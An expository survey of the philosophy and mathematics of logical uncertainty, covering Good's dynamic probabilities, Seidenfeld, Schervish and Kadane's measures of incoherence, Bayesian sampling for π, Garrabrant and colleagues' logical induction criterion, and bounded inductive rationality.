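Someone who has to bet on a digit of π could accept that their credences are incoherent and try to improve them. On this approach, the probability axioms describe where credences should end up, and a theory of bounded reasoning has to explain how to get closer. Some statisticians measure how incoherent a person's credences are and look for ways of learning that reduce the incoherence. Computer scientists have designed an algorithm whose credences start out incoherent and become coherent in the limit.

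### Probabilities that change through thinking

From 1950 onwards, I. J. Good argued that thinking alone can change a probability. A chess player considering a knight sacrifice can see the whole board and knows the rules, so whether the sacrifice wins is a question of logic. Suppose the player starts with a credence of 0.3 that it wins, raises this to 0.6 after finding that the obvious reply fails, and lowers it to 0.1 on noticing a better reply. Nothing on the board has changed, but each credence may have been reasonable at the time. Good later called such credences dynamic probabilities.

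As Garber objected, Good's method of repairing credences after each discovery does not specify which ones to change or by how much. It also gives no way to compare two people who have each overlooked a contradiction, even if one is much further from coherence than the other.

### An assistant who hides the question

Good also imagined an assistant, the "Statistician's Stooge", who sees all the data but passes on only what the statistician asks for. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, show how such an assistant could help someone learn about π while staying coherent. The statistician knows that π begins 3.14159 and wants the next digit. The assistant picks random points in a circle and reports only whether each one landed in a certain region. The region is the square from the earlier bet, so the chance of landing in it is 2/π, but the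 assistant keeps this secret. The statistician therefore treats the chance as an ordinary unknown quantity, θ, and can coherently start by spreading credence evenly over all values from 0 to 1.

In the example, the assistant picks 10¹⁶ points, and a fraction of 0.63661977236 land in the region. After conditionalizing, the statistician is more than 99.9 per cent sure that θ is between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The assistant knows that θ is 2/π, so if θ is in this range, π is between 3.141592 and 3.141593. The assistant can therefore report that, given the statistician's credences, the next digit is at least 99.9 per cent likely to be 2, which is correct. This method is slow, since picking that many points at a billion a second would take about four months.

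The device works only if the statistician ignores relevant information. If the assistant described the region, a coherent statistician would immediately have to be certain that θ is 2/π and would learn nothing from the points. But the assistant needs the description to determine whether a point landed inside, so someone working alone would have to both use the description and ignore it.

Seidenfeld and his co-authors also ask how the statistician could put everything they know about π into a replacement question for the assistant. In their example, the statistician cannot use the digits they already know without finding out θ's value, so they start as if θ could be anything from 0 to 1.

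### Measuring incoherence

Seidenfeld and his co-authors prefer to admit that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent. De Finetti's theory only distinguishes coherent credences from incoherent ones. But rounding coherent credences to either two or ten decimal places can make them incoherent, and rounding to two seems the worse mistake.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, measure how incoherent a person is by how much money an opponent could be sure of winning from them. Doubling every bet doubles the loss without changing the person's credences, so they divide the loss by the size of the bets. The largest ratio an opponent can achieve is the person's rate of incoherence.

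The person with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in the equivalent statements A and B is certain to lose 20 cents on a pair of $1 bets. The rate depends on how we measure the size of the bets:

| Measure of size | Size | Rate of incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Total stakes | $2.00 | 0.10 |
| The most the person could lose on each bet, added up | $1.20 | 0.17 |
| The most the opponent could lose on each bet, added up | $0.80 | 0.25 |

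Schervish and his co-authors call the rate based on stakes neutral, because it takes neither side's point of view.

They also applied their measures to statisticians who always test hypotheses at the 5 per cent level, however noisy the data. In one example, such a statistician acts as if their credence in a hypothesis were about 0.76 when the noise is low and about 0.67 when it is twice as high. The guaranteed loss divided by the most the statistician could lose gives a rate of about 0.08, half that of the person with credences of 0.6 and 0.4.

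### The rate for a mathematical constant

The method also covers numbers. Suppose a person will buy or sell, for p dollars, a contract that pays c dollars, where c is a mathematical constant such as π. If p is too high, an opponent sells them the contract, and if it is too low, the opponent buys it. Either way, the person is certain to lose |c − p| on each contract, so the neutral rate is

|c − p|.

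Someone who values π at 3 has a rate of about 0.14, and someone who values it at 22/7 has a rate of about 0.001.

The other two measures cannot make this distinction. The person's largest possible loss on a constant is the same as their certain loss, so the ratio of the two is always 1. The opponent cannot lose anything, and Schervish and colleagues set the rate to 1 in that case too. Both measures therefore jump from 0 to 1 when the price is wrong by any amount.

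A mathematical statement is a constant, c, that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.9 therefore has a neutral rate of 0.1 if the statement is a theorem and 0.9 if the axioms refute it. A person who has not worked out whether the statement is true cannot calculate their own rate, because they do not know c.

The measure can also rank credences strangely. If someone gives each possible value of a digit of π a credence of 0.1, an opponent who knows the digit can win 90 cents per dollar staked by betting only on the right value, so the neutral rate is 0.9. If they instead give each value a credence of 0.5, the rate is only 0.5, even though the credences add up to 5. Schervish and his co-authors also allow dividing by the largest single stake instead of the total, which gives rates of 1.8 and 5 and so reverses the order. A low rate is therefore a poor sign of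 sensible credences unless we have a reason to prefer one way of measuring the bets.

### New credences without new incoherence

An incoherent person still has to answer new questions, and a careless answer could let an opponent win at a higher rate. Suppose someone has credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in three possibilities, exactly one of which is true. They are then asked to price a ticket that pays nothing in the first case, $10 in the second and $20 in the third. Multiplying each prize by its credence gives

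0.2 × $0 + 0.3 × $10 + 0.4 × $20 = $11.

The credences add up to only 0.9. If we divide losses by the most the opponent could lose, any price from $11 to $13 leaves the rate unchanged. These are the prices the person could get by dividing the missing 0.1 among the three cases. If we divide by the most the person could lose, the range narrows to $11.50 to $12.50. For someone whose credences add up to 1, the only price that adds no incoherence is the expected value.

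A similar result holds for conditional bets. Suppose the person must price a bet that pays $1 if the third case is true but is called off if the second case is true. The Bayesian formula gives a price of 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 67 cents, and Seidenfeld and colleagues show that this price adds no incoherence either. They conclude that it makes sense even for someone who is not a coherent Bayesian to bet like one. They also warn that a rule for pricing such bets in advance differs from a rule for changing credences after learning something.

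### Reducing incoherence by sampling

Another of their results does concern learning. A person who wants to know 2/π can start with credences spread evenly from 0 to 1, pick random points in the circle, and apply Bayes' theorem after each one. No assistant has to hide anything, and the person knows that they are estimating a mathematical constant and that their starting credences are incoherent. As long as they give some credence to every neighbourhood of the right value and correctly judge how probable each sample is given each possible value, their credences will almost certainly concentrate on the right value, and the neutral rate will then fall to zero.

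At the start, the person's average estimate is 0.5, which is about 0.137 below 2/π. After the 10,000 points of the earlier simulation, the estimate is about 0.642, and the rate falls to about 0.005. This justifies simulations in a way the standard theory cannot. The procedure reliably brings the person's credences closer to 2/π, even though 2/π has only one possible value and the person is therefore not learning which of several is correct.

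It can also work for yes-or-no questions. In a standard test of whether an odd number is prime, a computer picks another number at random and does a short calculation with the two. Every prime passes, but a number that is not prime passes at most a quarter of the time. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.1 that a number is prime should therefore have a credence above 0.9999 after it passes ten independent tests.

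But most mathematical questions do not come with a test like this. To use Bayes' theorem, the person has to know how probable each result would be if the statement were true and if it were false. Nobody knew how likely the first ten trillion nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function were to lie on the critical line if the Riemann hypothesis was false. Mathematicians also learn from partial proofs and analogies, for which there is no obvious random sample.

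### Credences as market prices

Logical induction is meant to cover every statement that a formal language can express. Garrabrant and colleagues start from a problem with Hacking's proposal. He explained when people may ignore an implication, but not which credences they should have until someone proves it. A person who was almost certain, for no reason, that a remote digit of π is 9 would satisfy Hacking's axioms.

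In their model, a reasoner publishes a price between $0 and $1 every day for a share in each statement. The price is the reasoner's credence in the statement, and the share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares at the published prices. On day n, a trader's computing time is limited to some fixed power of n, so it can do more each day but cannot search through exponentially many possibilities.

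Some of the statements may never be proved or refuted, so a trader's shares are valued in every world that is still plausible. A plausible world is an assignment of true and false to the statements that obeys the truth tables and makes every statement proved so far true. A trader exploits the reasoner if the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed amount in any plausible world but can grow without limit. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

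This weakens the Dutch book argument by limiting the opponent's computing time and by allowing the reasoner to lose money, as long as no such opponent's winnings can grow without limit.

### Two equivalent statements at different prices

Suppose the reasoner prices A at 60 cents and B at 40 cents every day, and the theorem prover will prove on day 50 that they are equivalent. Each day, a trader sells 0.2 shares of A for 12 cents, buys 0.2 shares of B for 8 cents, and keeps the remaining 4 cents. Until the proof appears, A might be true and B false. In that case, by day 49 the trader would owe $9.80 on the shares of A it sold and have $1.96 in cash, a net loss of $7.84.

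On day 50, every world in which A and B differ stops being plausible. In the remaining worlds the trader's shares cancel out, so it is $2 ahead and gains another 4 cents each day. Its possible losses were bounded and its gains keep growing without limit, so it exploits the reasoner. A reasoner who meets the criterion therefore cannot keep the two prices apart for ever.

If the equivalence follows from truth tables, as with A and not-not-A, the trader need not wait for a proof, because the two statements agree in every plausible world from the start. Garrabrant and his co-authors use this pair to introduce traders.

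A stronger result applies when a program can quickly write down a new pair of equivalent statements every day, even if the proofs of equivalence take longer and longer to find. The gap on day n between the prices of the two statements in the nth pair must then shrink towards zero as n grows. If the gap were more than 5 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy the cheaper statement in one such pair, sell the more expensive one, wait for the proof and collect the profit before moving on to another pair. It would never risk more than about a dollar, but it would make 5 cents infinitely many times. The reasoner must therefore come to give equivalent statements nearly equal credences long before anyone proves them equivalent.

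### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that an algorithm can meet the criterion. It works by finding prices at which traders have nothing to gain.

The model requires a trader's orders to change continuously with price, so a tiny change in price produces only a tiny change in the number of shares ordered. If there is one trader and one statement, and the trader buys below 70 cents and sells above it, then it does neither at exactly 70 cents, and the algorithm can choose that price. If the trader would buy at every price, the algorithm sets the price to $1, where the trader cannot make a profit. If it would sell at every price, the algorithm sets the price to $0 for the same reason.

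With many statements, an order for one may depend on the prices of all the others. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem still guarantees that suitable prices exist. The algorithm tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever statements turn out to be true. The trader's total gain therefore stays below $1.

The algorithm has to do this for infinitely many traders at once, which it achieves by combining them into one:

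1. It lists every efficient trader by pairing each possible program with each possible limit on computing time.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's orders whenever it might lose more than its budget.
3. It adds up the orders, multiplying those of the kth trader with budget b by 2^(−k−b). Only the first n traders take part on day n, so the calculation is finite.
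4. It sets prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than $2. If any trader could gain without limit, its weighted gains would eventually exceed all the other traders' losses, and the combined trader would gain without limit too. The prices prevent that, so no efficient trader can exploit them.

Continuity also prevents a paradox. A sentence can be true exactly when its own price on a certain day is below 50 cents. If a trader bought that sentence at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price, the algorithm would have no stable price to set. Continuous traders cannot switch so abruptly from buying to selling. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, the prices approach 50 cents and get so close that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side of 50 cents they are on.

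### What the theorems guarantee

Every statement's price converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it at a low price and selling it at a high one. The limiting prices obey all the laws of probability. They are 1 for every theorem, 0 for every statement that can be disproved from the axioms, and strictly between 0 and 1 for every statement that can be neither proved nor disproved from them.

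Coherence in the limit is easy to achieve for theorems alone. A reasoner could give every statement a credence of 0 until it finds a proof, then raise the credence to 1. The more interesting results concern the credences a reasoner holds before it finds a proof.

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but checking its output takes 10 days for the first input, 100 for the second, 1,000 for the third and so on. There may be no proof that covers every input at once. But the statements "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" are quick to write down for each n, and each is a theorem. Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that the reasoner's credence in the nth statement on day n approaches 1 as n grows. The reasoner therefore becomes confident in later statements before the theorem prover can prove them, and its lead keeps growing. Its credence also approaches 1 in this way for any other list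 of theorems that a program can write down efficiently.

They compare this to the relationship between the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas without proofs, and someone in Hardy's position who had verified enough of them could reasonably start to trust new ones before checking them.

The reasoner also learns how statements are related, even when it cannot tell which are true. In the same example, its credences in the three possible outputs, 0, 1 and 2, eventually add up to about 1 for each new input.

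Another theorem covers Savage's bet on a digit of π. Consider a series of statements that particular digits of π are 7, where each digit is too remote for the reasoner to compute in time. Suppose a tenth of the statements are true and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an endless subseries in which the fraction is different. Then the reasoner's credence in the nth statement on day n approaches 0.1. If it stayed at 0.15, a trader could keep selling shares for 15 cents that were worth 10 cents on average.

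Savage's ordinary person would have the same credences, but here they follow from a requirement that a computable reasoner can meet. Once the reasoner has had time to compute a particular digit, its credence moves to 0 or 1.

Garrabrant and his co-authors list 17 properties that various philosophers and computer scientists have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their criterion to satisfy two of these: a program can compute the credences, and no efficient opponent can exploit them. The criterion also implies ten others, including versions of calibration and of trust in one's own future credences. No reasoner could have all 17, because some conflict.

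### What the criterion allows on a given day

All these guarantees concern the long run. If a reasoner meets the criterion and someone changes all its credences to 0 on day 23, it still meets the criterion, because a trader can make only a limited profit from one bad day. The same is true of any finite number of bad days. A reasoner that meets the criterion could therefore give the Riemann hypothesis a credence of 0.01 the day before a proof appeared, or give two obviously equivalent statements credences of 0 and 1 for the first million days.

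As with Demski's prior, no program can compute in general how close a credence is to its limit, so someone placing a single bet today cannot know whether the reasoner's credences are reliable yet.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds prices by exhaustive search, testing each list of prices against every relevant assignment of true and false to the statements that traders want to buy or sell. With 100 unrelated statements, there are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments to test for each list. The paper describes its account as theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

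On a particular day, the usual formula for conditional credences can even give meaningless results. In one of the paper's examples, the reasoner has not yet learned how "and" works for two statements, A and B, and gives "A and B" a credence of 0.12 but B a credence of only 0.01. The formula would then make the credence in A given B equal to 12, so the paper's definition sets a maximum of 1.

When a new proof appears, it rules out some worlds, which changes how much money each trader can risk, and the algorithm then searches for new prices. This is not conditionalization, because nothing requires a new price to equal the previous day's conditional price. The criterion cannot require each day's prices to follow from those of the day before, since changing any one day's prices would not violate it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical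 Non-Omniscience*, acknowledge that how the algorithm updates its credences is not very transparent, and that a more principled account of the individual steps may exist.

This leaves part of Garber's complaint about Good unanswered. Two reasoners can both meet the criterion and respond differently to the same proof without either making a mistake. MacFie expects similar subjectivity in "semi-rigorous" mathematics, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's term for the practice of accepting some results as very probably true without a complete proof.

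Even so, the criterion rules out more than Hacking's axioms do. Hacking's axioms would permit a reasoner to have a credence of 0.99 that a remote digit of π is 9, until somebody computed the digit. The criterion cannot rule out any single credence of this kind either, but it does rule out continuing to assign them to remote digits, because a very simple trader would win money from the reasoner.

### From credences to choices

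Logical induction gives a reasoner no guidance on which statements to think about. The algorithm works on whatever statements its traders trade, even if no decision depends on them. It therefore cannot help Hacking's binary bettor decide whether another step of multiplication is worthwhile.

In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed bounded inductive rationality, a related theory about choices instead of credences in every statement. An agent faces a series of decisions, such as a choice between 5 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if a remote digit of π is 7. Programs, which the theory calls hypotheses, each recommend an option and promise a specific reward. The agent estimates the reward of each choice it makes, and in the long run it must not overestimate its rewards on average. If an efficient hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent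 has to keep testing it and may reject it only if the rewards fall short of the promises.

One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction before each decision. Hypotheses bid for the right to choose, and the winner pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that bids more than its choices earn soon runs out of money, while one that chooses well can keep bidding.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer proved that these agents learn to value bets on random-looking digits at their average reward. In the example, the agent learns to value the ticket at about 10 cents and so prefers it to the 5 cents. It does not need to know the digit or have coherent credences about the rest of arithmetic. As with logical induction, though, the guarantee applies to an endless series of decisions, and the agent may choose badly any finite number of times. The theory also does not subtract anything from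 the rewards for the agent's own computing, so it does not settle when a person should stop calculating and place a bet.
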